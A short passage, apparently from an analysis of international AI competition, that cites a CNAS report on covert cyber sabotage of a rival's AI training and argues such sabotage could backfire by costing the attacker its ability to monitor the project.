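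Covert cyber sabotage would probably be the most tempting early step. According to the CNAS report, as quoted by TechRadar, such attacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But they could make the rival harder to monitor, as happened at Karaj, where sabotage left inspectors without their cameras. An AI company that found a foreign intruder interfering with its training would tighten its security, and the foreign government could lose its ability to track the project when it most needed to know how far the work had gone.
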